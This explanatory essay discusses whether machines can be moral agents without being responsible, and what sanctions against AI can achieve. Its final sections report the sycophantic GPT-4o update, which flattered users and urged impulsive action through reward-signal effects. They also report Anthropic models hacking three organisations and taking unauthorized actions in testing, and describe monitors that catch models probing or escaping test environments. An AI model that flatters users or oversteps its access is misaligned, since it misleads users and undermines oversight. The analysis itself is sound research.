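But he is also bringing her up. He talks to her about kindness before she fully understands it because that is how children come to understand it. He would not say the same to a three-month-old who had grabbed the tail by reflex. Between three months and two years, a child starts to grasp that others have feelings and that there are reasons not to hurt them, and responsibility depends on those same abilities. Pellegrino and Garasic point out that mental capacities often come in degrees, so responsibility may too. If so, the two-year-old already has a little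 responsibility, which her father is trying to increase, and she is not an example of an agent without any.

Someone who corrects an email filter has no such plans for it. She wants it to sort messages as she would, and she is satisfied once it does, even though it doesn't understand why advertisements annoy her. The father would be much less satisfied if his daughter left the cat alone only while he was watching.

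### Rescue dogs and mosquitoes

Floridi and Sanders anticipated that readers might treat children as a special case, since children are potentially responsible, so they turned to trained search-and-rescue dogs. The dogs often save lives, and the people they find are grateful, but for the dogs the search is a game. Floridi and Sanders concluded that the dogs are moral agents, capable of causing good or evil, but are not responsible.

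The dog is their best example, because nobody expects a dog to become responsible later. It is also plausible that dogs act. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, counts dogs as agents along with people, and contrasts them with trees, which grow leaves without doing anything. Himma thinks dogs lack the ability to deliberate about reasons. So there can be agents that are not responsible.

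It is less clear that the dog is a moral agent. The search is morally good because it saves someone's life, and the dog isn't interested in that. It searches just as eagerly for a volunteer hiding in a training exercise. In a doctoral thesis on responsibility for the harm that autonomous systems cause, Porter distinguishes morally relevant agents, which can harm a member of the moral community, from agents that act morally, which act for moral reasons. A mosquito that gives a sleeping person malaria is morally relevant, but it would be silly to accuse it of acting immorally. Porter proposes a "mosquito test", which a definition of a moral agent fails if it includes mosquitoes.

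Floridi and Sanders's definition probably fails this test. Mosquitoes respond to their surroundings, fly off unprompted, and can learn to avoid a smell they associate with being swatted. They can also cause evil. Floridi and Sanders might accept that mosquitoes are moral agents, since they counted animals as moral agents, and Porter presents the test as a constraint on definitions without arguing for it. But if they do, their moral agents are only what Porter calls morally relevant agents, and hardly anyone denies that machines can be those.

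The step from dogs to machines is also doubtful. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, disputes the philosopher John Sullins's similar comparison between dogs and robots. One obvious difference is that a rescue dog has a mind. It enjoys the chase and wants the toy it gets as a reward. So while a dog may be a good example of agency without responsibility, it isn't an example of the "mind-less morality" that Floridi and Sanders were defending.

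### Oedipus and agent-regret

An oracle told Oedipus that he would kill his father and marry his mother. He fled from the couple he believed to be his parents, killed a stranger in a quarrel on the road, and married the widowed queen of Thebes. The stranger and the queen were his real parents. According to Floridi and Sanders, Oedipus was accountable for these evils because he was their source, but he was not responsible for them because he had tried his best to avoid them. They thought this tension made his story a tragedy.

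Oedipus, though, is an ordinary responsible adult with an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a plainer example, in which someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. Her ignorance is a reason not to blame her, but she still caused the explosion. Oedipus's ignorance is also a limited excuse. He did not know that he was killing his father, but he knew that he was killing a man, and people can ask him to justify that.

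It would therefore be unfair to blame Oedipus for killing his father, but not a conceptual mistake. Floridi and Sanders had already set unfairness aside as irrelevant to machines, so their example is the wrong kind. It shows that somebody can be the source of an evil without being to blame for it, but not that something can be a moral agent if blaming it never makes sense.

The example does suggest that being the source of an evil matters morally even when nobody is to blame, which would help answer the charge that accountability is only causation. Bernard Williams argued for something like this in his 1976 essay "Moral Luck", using the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any spectator, and he may also feel something different in kind, a wish to make amends. Williams called this "agent-regret". The driver's friends will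 tell him, correctly, that it wasn't his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he agreed immediately and felt no worse than a passer-by. Williams discussed Oedipus in similar terms in *Shame and Necessity* (1993). The terrible thing Oedipus discovers is that he did it, and Williams thought we understand his horror because what we have done matters in our lives even when we never intended it.

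So Williams gives a reason, separate from blame and prevention, to care about who the source was. But that reason applies to agents who can look back on what they did, which is a problem for Floridi and Sanders. The driver feels agent-regret, but his lorry does not. Even if the lorry had been driving itself, nobody would think less of it for feeling no regret. The engineers who designed its brakes might feel something like the driver's regret, and the child's parents might want to hear from them.

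Williams's essay was also about luck. In his reply, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel asked about people who are equally careless but whose carelessness has different results. For example, two drivers might neglect their brakes, and a child might run out in front of only one of them. Many people put more blame on the driver who kills the child, though the two differ only in luck. Porter cites the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's answer that the unlucky driver is to blame for more things than the other driver but is no more blameworthy.

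Zimmerman's answer requires something close to Floridi and Sanders's distinction. We decide what each driver is to blame for by identifying what he was the source of, and only one was the source of a death. How blameworthy each driver is depends on how careless he was, and they were equally careless. This is good support for separating identification from evaluation. But both drivers are responsible people, so the example doesn't show whether anything other than a responsible person could be a moral agent.

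All of Floridi and Sanders's examples involve minds, except the river, which isn't an agent. To support a mindless morality, they needed an agent that has no mind but that people already judge morally. Their closest example was a company. People call companies dishonest or unfair, and a company arguably has no mind of its own, but it acts through directors and employees who have minds.

### Action and behaviour

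Several critics think that a moral agent that isn't responsible is a contradiction, or at least a misuse of words. In *Moral Agency Without Responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues (2020) examined the accounts of Floridi and two other philosophers of technology, Deborah Johnson and Peter-Paul Verbeek, and concluded that only human beings should be called moral agents. They didn't deny that what computers do is morally important, but argued that people and computers are different kinds of thing and bring about results in different ways, and that using one term for both makes it harder to describe either correctly.

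A defender of Floridi and Sanders can answer that they also distinguish people from computers, but in different words, calling both "accountable" and only people "responsible". If so, Fritz and colleagues have raised a question of clarity, and a reader who remembers the definitions will not be misled. This fairly answers a charge of confusion, but it is hard for readers to set aside what "moral agent" and "accountable" usually mean.

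Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) make a deeper objection in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, based on a distinction between action and mere behaviour. All behaviour has causes, but only an action can also be explained by the agent's own beliefs, wishes and intentions. If someone drinks a glass of milk, for example, we can explain this by her belief that the milk will quench her thirst. A system that sorts job applicants or diagnoses patients may make decisions with serious moral consequences, but that does not show that it understands justice or harm. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri conclude that such a system behaves but does not act, and that something that cannot act cannot be a moral agent.

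They also reject Floridi's argument that nobody has direct access to an agent's mental states. They point out that people never feel one another's pain, yet pain is central to moral judgement. They are right that something can be important even when it is difficult to find out, and courts regularly have to work out what a defendant intended. *Do others mind?* nevertheless argues against making internal mental states a condition of moral agency at all. Floridi and Sanders could reply more cautiously that they never dismissed intentions, but only postponed considering them until the question of responsibility comes up.

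Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri consider the objection that their view is prejudiced in favour of human beings. They answer that the connection between agency and mind comes from an analysis of what it is to act. They add that the standard account doesn't treat all human beings as moral agents, since it leaves out babies, young children and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. For these reasons, the charge of prejudice fails.

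The best defence against Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri is to ask how much of their dispute with Floridi and Sanders is about the facts. People do explain what some machines do by giving reasons, as when they say that a chess program gave up a knight to expose its opponent's king. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri would call this a metaphor, and Floridi and Sanders can accept that because their definition of a moral agent does not mention reasons. Both sides agree that machines affect people for good and ill, and that blaming machines is pointless. Floridi and Sanders call such machines moral agents, while Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri say only that they have a "moral role".

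Their examples of a moral role are a device that prompts drivers to fasten their seat belts and an algorithm that removes racial or religious discrimination from loan decisions. Like Brey's "moral factor", the term "moral role" doesn't distinguish a device that always does the same thing from a program that learns. That is a reason to keep Floridi and Sanders's category, but "adaptive source" would mark the difference equally well without the word "agent".

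### Virtual responsibility

Coeckelbergh agrees with Floridi and Sanders that moral judgments about machines cannot depend on proof of what goes on inside them. But he thinks that people who see someone as a moral agent also hold that agent responsible, and he doesn't want to separate moral agency from responsibility. He proposes basing both on appearance. People hold a colleague to a promise without first examining her mind. They treat her as free and responsible because she appears to be. Coeckelbergh thinks that even a court can judge what a defendant was thinking only from appearances, though some reconstructions of the crime are better than others.

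Coeckelbergh uses the terms "virtual agency" and "virtual responsibility" for what people ascribe on this basis. To the extent that a robot appeared to deliberate and to know right from wrong, people would be justified in holding it virtually responsible. Any blame or punishment should be virtual too, and the robot would only need to appear unhappy. He doubted that such punishment would do much good, and suspected that it would make society less humane. He also thought in 2009 that no existing robot came close to looking like a moral agent, so people should blame users and designers when things went wrong. Chatbots that apologise and give reasons for what they did now come much closer.

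He has two complaints about Floridi and Sanders. The first is that they present their approach as free of human bias, although "system" is a human concept that people devised for things they make. The second is that they describe machines in technical terms that are supposed to reveal what machines really are, as though ordinary people's experience of them were an illusion. The first complaint seems fair. The second is less fair, because an observer who watches H and W through a camera also relies on appearances.

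The two views differ in their choice of appearances. Suppose two surgical robots run the same software and make the same fatal mistake. One has an expressive face and says that it is sorry, and the other is a plain metal arm. By Coeckelbergh's standard, people might be justified in holding the robot with the face responsible and not the arm. A manufacturer could then decide whether its products were responsible by choosing whether to give them faces. Coeckelbergh can reply that some perceptions are more adequate than others. But it is hard to see what could make a perception of the robot more adequate except its fit with the facts about how the robot works.

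Coeckelbergh compares moral life to the theatre, where the audience doesn't ask whether the actor really has his character's feelings. But the comparison counts against his view. People who have watched Macbeth murder the king don't hold the actor responsible, however convincing he was, because they know he was acting. They know much the same about a robot with a sorry expression. Floridi and Sanders's view handles these cases better, because it holds that the two surgical robots are equally accountable and that neither is responsible.

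### Are machines moral agents?

The argument about H and W might show that machines are moral agents even if the examples of children, dogs and Oedipus don't. Floridi and Sanders argued that because nobody watching the camera could tell which attendant was human, anyone who calls one of them a moral agent must say the same of the other. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) objects to the choice of camera, arguing that no level of abstraction is natural and that this one is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality. On a camera without sound, a man telling the truth looks just like a man telling a lie, so the camera is the wrong instrument for finding out whether they are doing the same thing.

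Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri make the related point that describing a thing differently does not change its nature. A self-driving car may look like a decision-maker at one level of abstraction, but that doesn't give it a mind. Floridi and Sanders would answer that nothing is an agent except at some level, and that people should choose the level to suit their purpose. This answer is consistent, but it weakens their conclusion to the claim that a machine is a moral agent at the level of the camera. An opponent can accept that and add that moral purposes require a level that includes intentions. The camera and the patients' records may be enough to check whether the hospital's equipment is safe, but deciding whether H murdered the patient requires knowing what H was trying to do.

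Floridi and Sanders's remaining argument is that their concept is useful. It lets people judge what an agent did without thinking of punishment, makes them less likely to insist on holding somebody responsible, and lets them stop searching for a guilty individual when there isn't one. These are real advantages, at least if people search properly before they stop. But they all come from distinguishing the source of a harm from a person who is to blame for it. A coroner already does this without regarding anything in the hospital as an artificial moral agent.

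The distinction between accountability and responsibility is sound. The coroner's duties, the two careless drivers and the story of Oedipus all support it, and none of the critics gives a good reason to abandon it. The claim that machines are moral agents has no comparable support. It follows from Floridi and Sanders's definition, and anyone who adopts the definition for that reason should be prepared to accept that mosquitoes are moral agents too.

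## What can sanctions achieve against an agent that cannot be blamed?

Somebody has to decide what to do with a harmful machine, whether or not it is a moral agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders propose three measures, which they call censure. They use the word for any measure against an agent that does wrong, without implying that the agent is to blame. They based the three on the ways societies treat people who break accepted rules.

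| Against people | Against artificial agents | In antivirus software |
|---|---|---|
| Mild social censure | Monitoring and modification | Notification and repair |
| Isolation | Removal to a disconnected part of the network | Quarantine |
| Capital punishment | Deletion without backup | Deletion |

Floridi and Sanders themselves compare these measures to antivirus software. The comparison shows that the measures are practical, since people have quarantined infected files for decades without considering whether the files deserved it. But most infected files are not agents in Floridi and Sanders's sense. An infected spreadsheet doesn't learn from experience, yet quarantine works on it as well as it would on an agent.

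Floridi and Sanders expected some readers to find it absurd to hold programs to an ethical standard. They replied that the international chess federation rates human and artificial players by the same Elo system. (In practice the federation rates people, and enthusiasts keep separate lists for programs using much the same method.) The system predicts that a player rated A will score an average of 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) points per game against a player rated B, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A player rated 200 points above her opponent should therefore average about 0.76 points per game. Ratings depend only on the results of games, so it makes no difference whether either player has a mind. This makes Elo a good model for the threshold function, which also needs only observable behaviour, but a poor model for censure, because a low rating is not a reproach and players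 are not isolated for losing.

Floridi and Sanders turned to the 1992 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, for the content of the standard. Sixteen of the code's 24 rules concern ethical behaviour, such as avoiding harm, being honest and respecting privacy. Floridi and Sanders thought all but one of the sixteen made sense for artificial agents, and that the general ones could form part of an agent's specification. The exception was the duty to improve public understanding of computing, and they weren't sure it was reasonable to expect this of human engineers either.

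The ACM wrote its code of ethics for readers who already know what harm is. Someone who wants an email filter to avoid harm has to specify which of the things it can observe count as harmful, and that means choosing a threshold. The code also treats violations as inconsistent with membership. Floridi and Sanders noted that this presupposes a list of member agents from which somebody could remove the unethical ones. An engineer who loses her membership may also lose her reputation, while a program would lose nothing. But customers would learn not to buy the program, so the list would work like a register of safe products.

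They also suggested that it might be time for agencies to police artificial agents. In their view, societies formed police forces, courts and prisons as dealings between people became more complex and less immediate, and the web was reaching a similar stage. They did not say what such an agency would do, but it would at least have to find the computers running a program and persuade or compel their owners to grant access.

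### Desert and deterrence

Lawyers and philosophers usually give several reasons for punishing people: offenders deserve it, and punishment deters crime, stops offenders from committing more crimes, may reform them, and expresses condemnation. Floridi and Sanders accepted that artificial agents deserve no blame, so none of their three measures can serve the first purpose, retribution.

Desert also limits punishment. *‘Hard AI Crime’* (2024) explains that, on one common view, punishment may aim to prevent crime but must never exceed what the offender deserves. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of executing someone for jaywalking, which would be wrong even if it saved lives overall. They see no reason to think this limit protects AI systems, which in their view have no experiences or well-being.

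Without that limit, the three measures no longer form a scale of severity. Human penalties range from mild to terrible for the offender, but measures against a machine matter for the harm or inconvenience they cause the people who use it. It would be deeply unjust to sentence people on this principle. But a company might sensibly delete a filter that had misfiled a few newsletters, because installing a new one takes a minute. It might also keep the software of a surgical robot that had killed a patient, because engineers needed to study it.

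Punishment can deter the offender from offending again, or it can deter others. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that it can deter only agents who recognise that their own choices resemble those of someone who was punished. An email filter does not change its behaviour when its owner deletes another filter. Abbott and Sarch agreed that AI systems, as people ran them in 2019, would probably not respond to punishment. But they thought that the prospect of losing a valuable system might make its developers, owners and users more careful. This is plausible, but it would deter people rather than the system, and a fine would do that more directly without destroying anything useful.

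*‘Hard AI Crime’* proposes a system of deterrence, separate from criminal law, for the machines that do weigh costs. Suppose, for example, that a trading program learns to manipulate a market, that the manipulation earns it 10 units of profit, and that a regulator who detects it takes away 30. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 30 = 6 units, so manipulation is still profitable. At 50 per cent, the expected penalty is 15 units and manipulation is no longer profitable.

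A program that maximises expected profit will respond to penalties without fear or shame, so deterrence does not require blame. But the penalties must count against the program's score. If its designers left them out, a fine of a million units would not change its behaviour. Designers who can include the regulator's penalty in the score could also penalise manipulation themselves, without waiting for the program to break the law.

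Agents built on language models may respond to penalties in another way, because they can read about them. Suppose that several such agents set prices in a simulated market and stop colluding once their instructions mention a fine. They may simply have taken the warning as an instruction not to collude. An experimenter could test this by varying the size of the fine and including a version in which collusion is forbidden but carries no penalty. If the agents collude just as rarely in that version, they are obeying the rule rather than avoiding the fine. A regulator would then gain nothing by raising the fine, but a clearer rule might help a great deal.

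### Incapacitation and reform

Sanctions can prevent an agent from doing harm even if it cannot be blamed. Disconnecting a program stops it from acting, much as prison stops a burglar from breaking into houses, and deleting it does so permanently if no other copy exists. Societies also detain some people because they are dangerous rather than guilty, though Abbott and Sarch do not count preventive detention as punishment.

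Police once arrested a program. Random Darknet Shopper was a work of art that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace and had its purchases sent to a Swiss gallery, which exhibited them. The purchases included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. In 2015 the police took the program into custody along with what it had bought, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. Custody incapacitated the program, but the artists could have done the same by no longer giving it money.

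Modifying an artificial agent corresponds to reforming a person. Reform is supposed to work by getting the person to understand why what she did was wrong. An engineer who adjusts a filter does not give it reasons. Floridi and Sanders noticed this difference and remarked that re-engineering could be a rather nasty punishment for people.

The difference might be smaller for the machines that the philosopher Zac Cogley imagines in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. These future military robots can tell soldiers from civilians, learn from experience and revise their judgements when people criticise them. Cogley calls the state that prompts a revision "machine guilt", and it need not involve any feeling. A robot in this state represents an action as wrong, represents how wrong it was, and changes how it evaluates such actions in future.

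Cogley was replying to Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who argued against autonomous weapons in 2007. In Sparrow's example, an uncrewed aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow thought that nobody could fairly be punished, because the programmers might have warned that the machine could attack the wrong targets, the commander did not determine its targets, and the machine could not suffer. Cogley answers that we make offenders suffer partly because guilt is painful and people need to feel it in order to learn. He thinks it would be better if a robot could learn the same lesson without pain. He concedes that treatment that does no harm may, by definition, not be punishment, so he uses "punishment*" to mean disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation.

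This is a good reply to anyone who values punishment only for its effects. A retributivist will object that a soldier who massacres prisoners deserves to be punished even if he has nothing left to learn. Cogley thinks his robots would deserve blame too, since they could do wrong and acknowledge it. But if Floridi and Sanders are right that a machine deserves no blame, this part of his case supports punishing a robot only for what the robot would learn, and destroying it would teach it nothing. Cogley asks why engineers shouldn't build robots that revise their judgements as soon as somebody tells them they have done wrong. He says the choice depends on how closely people want the practice to resemble human punishment. If the aim is reform, telling the robot is clearly better, because it is quicker and nobody has to disable it first.

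### Condemnation and the wish to punish

A conviction is also a public statement that the victim was wronged. The victim and the public can understand it even if the offender cannot, so it may still serve this purpose when the offender is a machine. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argued that revenge against robots may be necessary to satisfy the people they harm. Deletion would probably serve this purpose best, because it is final and easier for a bereaved family to understand than a software update.

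People sometimes hold machines to account. Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game where players had to find at least seven objects. Every player succeeded, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the players attributed some accountability to the robot, while nobody attributed any to a vending machine. The experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the players were judging only the appearance of agency.

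Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked people directly about punishment in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They recruited 3,315 US residents online and gave each a story in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm in medicine or war, either under human supervision or completely autonomously. Participants then rated the agent on scales from 0 to 3.

| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Human beings |
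|---|---|---|
| How responsible it was | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much to punish it | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware it was | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Respondents who read about a machine also answered questions on scales from −2 to 2. On average, they denied that punishing it would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter it from future offences (−0.75), though they thought it could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They also opposed giving machines physical independence (−0.55) and letting them own assets (−0.96), which they would need to pay compensation. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to match the US population, gave similar results.

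Lima and colleagues see a contradiction in people wanting to punish machines while thinking it would not work. The contradiction arises partly because different people hold these two views. Answers about punishment varied widely, and a significant number of participants wanted none at all. Those who expected punishment to deter machines also tended to want more of it, but the correlation was modest (0.34), and most participants wanted some punishment whatever they thought about its effects.

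Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to punish machines in the hope of reforming them. Their results count against this, because people who thought machines could learn were no keener to punish them (correlation −0.02). A wish to express condemnation would fit the results better, but the survey did not measure it. The survey also did not establish whether people would still want to punish the machine once a court had punished its manufacturer.

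The philosopher John Danaher says there is a "retribution gap" when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) warns of a similar "satisfaction gap" if the law's response to harm by AI disappoints the public, and calls for research into what would satisfy victims.

Even if deleting the agent would satisfy victims, that might not justify it. Abbott and Sarch cite the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that if it is unjust for a crowd to demand blood, it is also unjust to give the crowd what it wants. The objection is weaker for a filter, since deleting it wrongs nobody except perhaps its owner. But Abbott and Sarch also worry that punishing machines would encourage people to see them as equal to humans, and might make people crueller to one another. An inquiry that established what had happened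 and publicly declared that the victims had been wronged would avoid both dangers, though nobody knows yet whether victims would find it enough.

### Convicting a machine

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed that courts convict machines of crimes. His paper *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) distinguished three kinds of case. If someone uses a machine as an innocent instrument, as an adult might use a five-year-old to deliver drugs, that person is guilty. Programmers or users may also be guilty of an offence that they did not intend but should have foreseen. The machine may be directly liable if it meets the legal requirements of the offence.

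Hallevy adapts the usual penalties to machines by asking what each does to a human being and what would do the same to a machine. Capital punishment, which takes away life, becomes deletion of the software. Imprisonment, which takes away liberty, becomes a period out of use. Community service needs little change, since machines can work for the public, and a machine with no money can work instead of paying a fine.

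These penalties look much like Floridi and Sanders's measures, though Hallevy intended them as punishment. The conversion keeps the form of each penalty but often loses the effect that gave it a purpose. A year in prison takes a year of a person's life and gives her time to think about what she did, but a program switched off for a year is unchanged when it is switched back on and still has whatever fault led to the conviction.

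Abbott and Sarch took the idea of punishing AI seriously but rejected it. They focused on harms for which no human is criminally to blame. In one of their examples, a program buys course materials for new Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die, even though everyone who built or used the program took reasonable care.

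Most crimes require a guilty mind, such as an intention to cause harm or reckless disregard for the risk of it. Courts can convict a company by attributing an employee's intentions to it, but in the Harvard case nobody has a guilty mind that a court could attribute to the program. Legislators could create offences that require no guilty mind. But even these normally require a voluntary act, so legislators would also have to change that rule or impose special duties on machines. Alternatively, courts could define intention for machines. Abbott and Sarch sketch a definition but consider it too speculative to rely on.

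They also ask whether anything people did to a machine would be punishment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition of punishment requires, among other things, "pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant", and they assume that machines feel neither pain nor displeasure. They reply that "normally" leaves room for exceptions, since prison is still a punishment for a murderer who wants to go there. They then consider the philosopher Philippa Foot's view that some things are good or bad for a plant because of how it lives and grows, even though it feels nothing. Perhaps deletion is similarly bad for a program.

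Joel Feinberg disagreed with such views because he thought that only a being with at least rudimentary cognition could have interests. But even if Foot's view extends to machines, it has an awkward consequence for censure. If sorting mail well is good for a filter, then correcting its mistakes is good for it too, as pruning is good for a rose. Monitoring and modification would then benefit the filter, and only disconnection and deletion could punish it.

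Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that the drawbacks are too great. Punishing AI would require large changes to criminal law, could burden innocent owners, and might gradually lead to legal rights for machines. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. This seems right, because the main benefits they found, more careful developers and some comfort for victims, depend on people rather than on the machine.

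### Is censure just repair?

The three measures best serve the aims of incapacitation and reform. Manufacturers pursue much the same aims when they inspect faulty goods, take them off the market, and repair or scrap them. Floridi and Sanders themselves described monitoring and modification as "maintenance".

A repaired kettle usually works until a part wears out, but a filter that keeps learning may develop a new fault within days of being corrected, so its owner has to keep monitoring it. If a machine responds to criticism, ordinary users can also correct some of its faults by talking to it. These differences are good reasons to treat a learning agent as an unusual kind of product, but they don't make correcting it a form of punishment.

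### Forfeited carts and hanged pigs

English law once treated an object that caused a person's death as a "deodand", from the Latin for something to be given to God. Abbott and Sarch cite the rule that if a man fell from a tree and died, the tree was forfeit. In practice, a coroner's jury valued the object, and the owner usually paid that sum to the Crown or to a local lord who held the right to it. The jury did not have to find fault in the owner or intent in the object.

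The deodand therefore resembles Floridi and Sanders's proposal, since it identified the source of a harm without blaming it. But it did little for safety, because an owner who had paid could keep using the cart. It became controversial when juries began to apply it to railways. After a crash near Sonning in 1841, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and gave families the right to claim damages when someone's wrongful act or neglect had killed a relative.

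Animal trials, by contrast, used the language of guilt. Cogley mentions pigs executed for murder, locusts convicted of destroying crops and a cockerel sentenced to death for laying an egg. At Savigny in Burgundy in 1457, a court condemned a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy. It spared her six piglets, though they had blood on them, because nobody could prove that they had taken part. Killing the sow without a trial would have made the village just as safe, so the trial must have had some other purpose, perhaps to show the boy's family and neighbours that the authorities took his death seriously.

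English courts now deal with dangerous dogs in a way closer to censure. A court can order a dog's destruction, or let it live on condition that its owner keeps it under control, for instance by muzzling it. The order depends mainly on how dangerous the dog is likely to be, and doesn't require anyone to treat the dog as wicked. The owner appears in court and has to carry out the conditions.

A dog is also easier to sanction than software because there is only one dog. With deodands, it was sometimes unclear how much of a thing had caused the death. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone explained that if a man died by falling from the wheel of a stationary cart, only the wheel was forfeit. If a moving cart ran him over, the whole cart and its load were forfeit, because their weight had made the injury worse. It is much harder to say how much of a software system caused a harm.

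### A thousand copies

Suppose an insurance company uses a thousand instances, or running copies, of a language model to decide claims. All the instances share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, but each keeps its own record of the claims it has handled that day. One instance wrongly rejects a seriously ill customer's claim. An order to disconnect the agent that did this could mean stopping that instance, stopping all thousand, or also withdrawing the weights from every other use.

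The right choice depends on where the fault is. If the instance relied on a misleading document it had read that morning, stopping that instance would be enough, and the other 999 could be left alone.

But suppose the fault is in the weights and causes one such error in every 10,000 claims. If each of the 1,000 instances handles 100 claims a day, the company can expect 1,000 × 100 / 10,000 = 10 errors a day. Even if it stopped the offending instances every evening, the equivalent of a death sentence, and replaced them with fresh copies, it would still expect 10 errors the next day.

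Floridi and Sanders's threshold does not determine what to stop. Suppose a thousand instances with the same fault each make 100 claims in a day, and 10 of the 100,000 claims are wrong. If the tolerance is 0.1 per cent, an instance that makes one error has an error rate of 1 per cent and counts as evil. The roughly 990 instances that make no errors count as good, though they have the same fault. The group also counts as good, because its error rate is 0.01 per cent.

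To prevent more errors, people have to find the cause, which here means examining the weights and the code. But at that level of abstraction the system may no longer count as an agent, as with Menace once somebody opens the matchboxes. So the level at which it is an agent may be the wrong one for deciding how to modify it.

The difficulty is smaller when copies learn separately, like the two email filters, one corrected patiently by its owner and the other carelessly. An order against an artificial agent then has a definite target. The target is much less definite when the copies share their weights and last only as long as their task. Threatening to delete such an instance would also be odd, since it is about to end anyway.

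Deletion without backup is the hardest sanction to carry out. It requires finding every copy of the weights, including those customers have downloaded. Other developers may also have used the weights to train new models that still have the fault. Abbott and Sarch add that programs running on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly, may be particularly hard to deactivate. Even the Swiss police would have had to seize every copy of Random Darknet Shopper to prevent it from running elsewhere. If a backup survives, deletion is only a form of disconnection, because somebody can restore the program.

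Withdrawing the weights everywhere would also affect people who had nothing to do with the insurance claims. A hospital might be safely using the same model to schedule operations and would have to find a replacement, which is a reason to check whether the fault affects its work before taking the model away. If the company deleted the last copy immediately, nobody could examine it to find out why it had rejected the claim. The company would do better to stop the instances that decide claims, keep a copy offline for its engineers, and delete nothing until they have found the cause.

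## How are AI systems monitored, modified, disconnected and deleted in practice?

AI companies and regulators already monitor, modify, disconnect and delete AI systems. Floridi and Sanders proposed these measures as ways to censure an artificial agent, but a company can also withdraw a product without censuring anything. Three questions help distinguish censure from ordinary product safety: whom people address when a system does harm, who pays for the remedy, and whether anyone treats the system itself as the source of a wrong.

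### The sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most users of its chatbot ChatGPT were talking to at the time. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

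OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes click thumbs-up because a response agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked like an improvement had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

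For example, suppose a user wants to spend his savings on a doubtful business. An honest response scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If quality has a weight of 0.9 and approval a weight of 0.1, the honest response scores higher overall, at 0.85 to 0.54. If the weights are equal, the flattering response scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65.

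Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In Floridi and Sanders's terms, the update was within its tolerance, but the threshold function partly measured how much people enjoyed being flattered.

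OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. This is close to Floridi and Sanders's suggestion that a professional code of ethics could form part of an agent's specification. But OpenAI had not turned this rule against sycophancy into a test that could stop a release. It promised to do so, and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when other metrics looked good.

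OpenAI called the model "sycophantic", a word for a fault of character, but its explanation covers reward signals, missing tests and a management decision, all of which were the work of people. The company addressed that explanation to users and accepted that interpreting their feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". It paid for the rollback, and users bore whatever harm a few days of bad advice had done. The rollback replaced the sycophantic model with an older one and so did not reform it.

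### Monitoring agents that act

Newer AI models can run programs and use websites, so they can do harm directly and not only through the people who listen to them. Companies therefore have to monitor what the models do as well as what they write. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked into three other organisations. People had helped to make this possible. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models were deliberately run without their normal cybersecurity safeguards, and that in one case another company's misconfigured test environment gave the model access to the internet.

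Anthropic then built an automatic monitor. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that it looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has a similar system. Fortune (2026) reports that it should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that it automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

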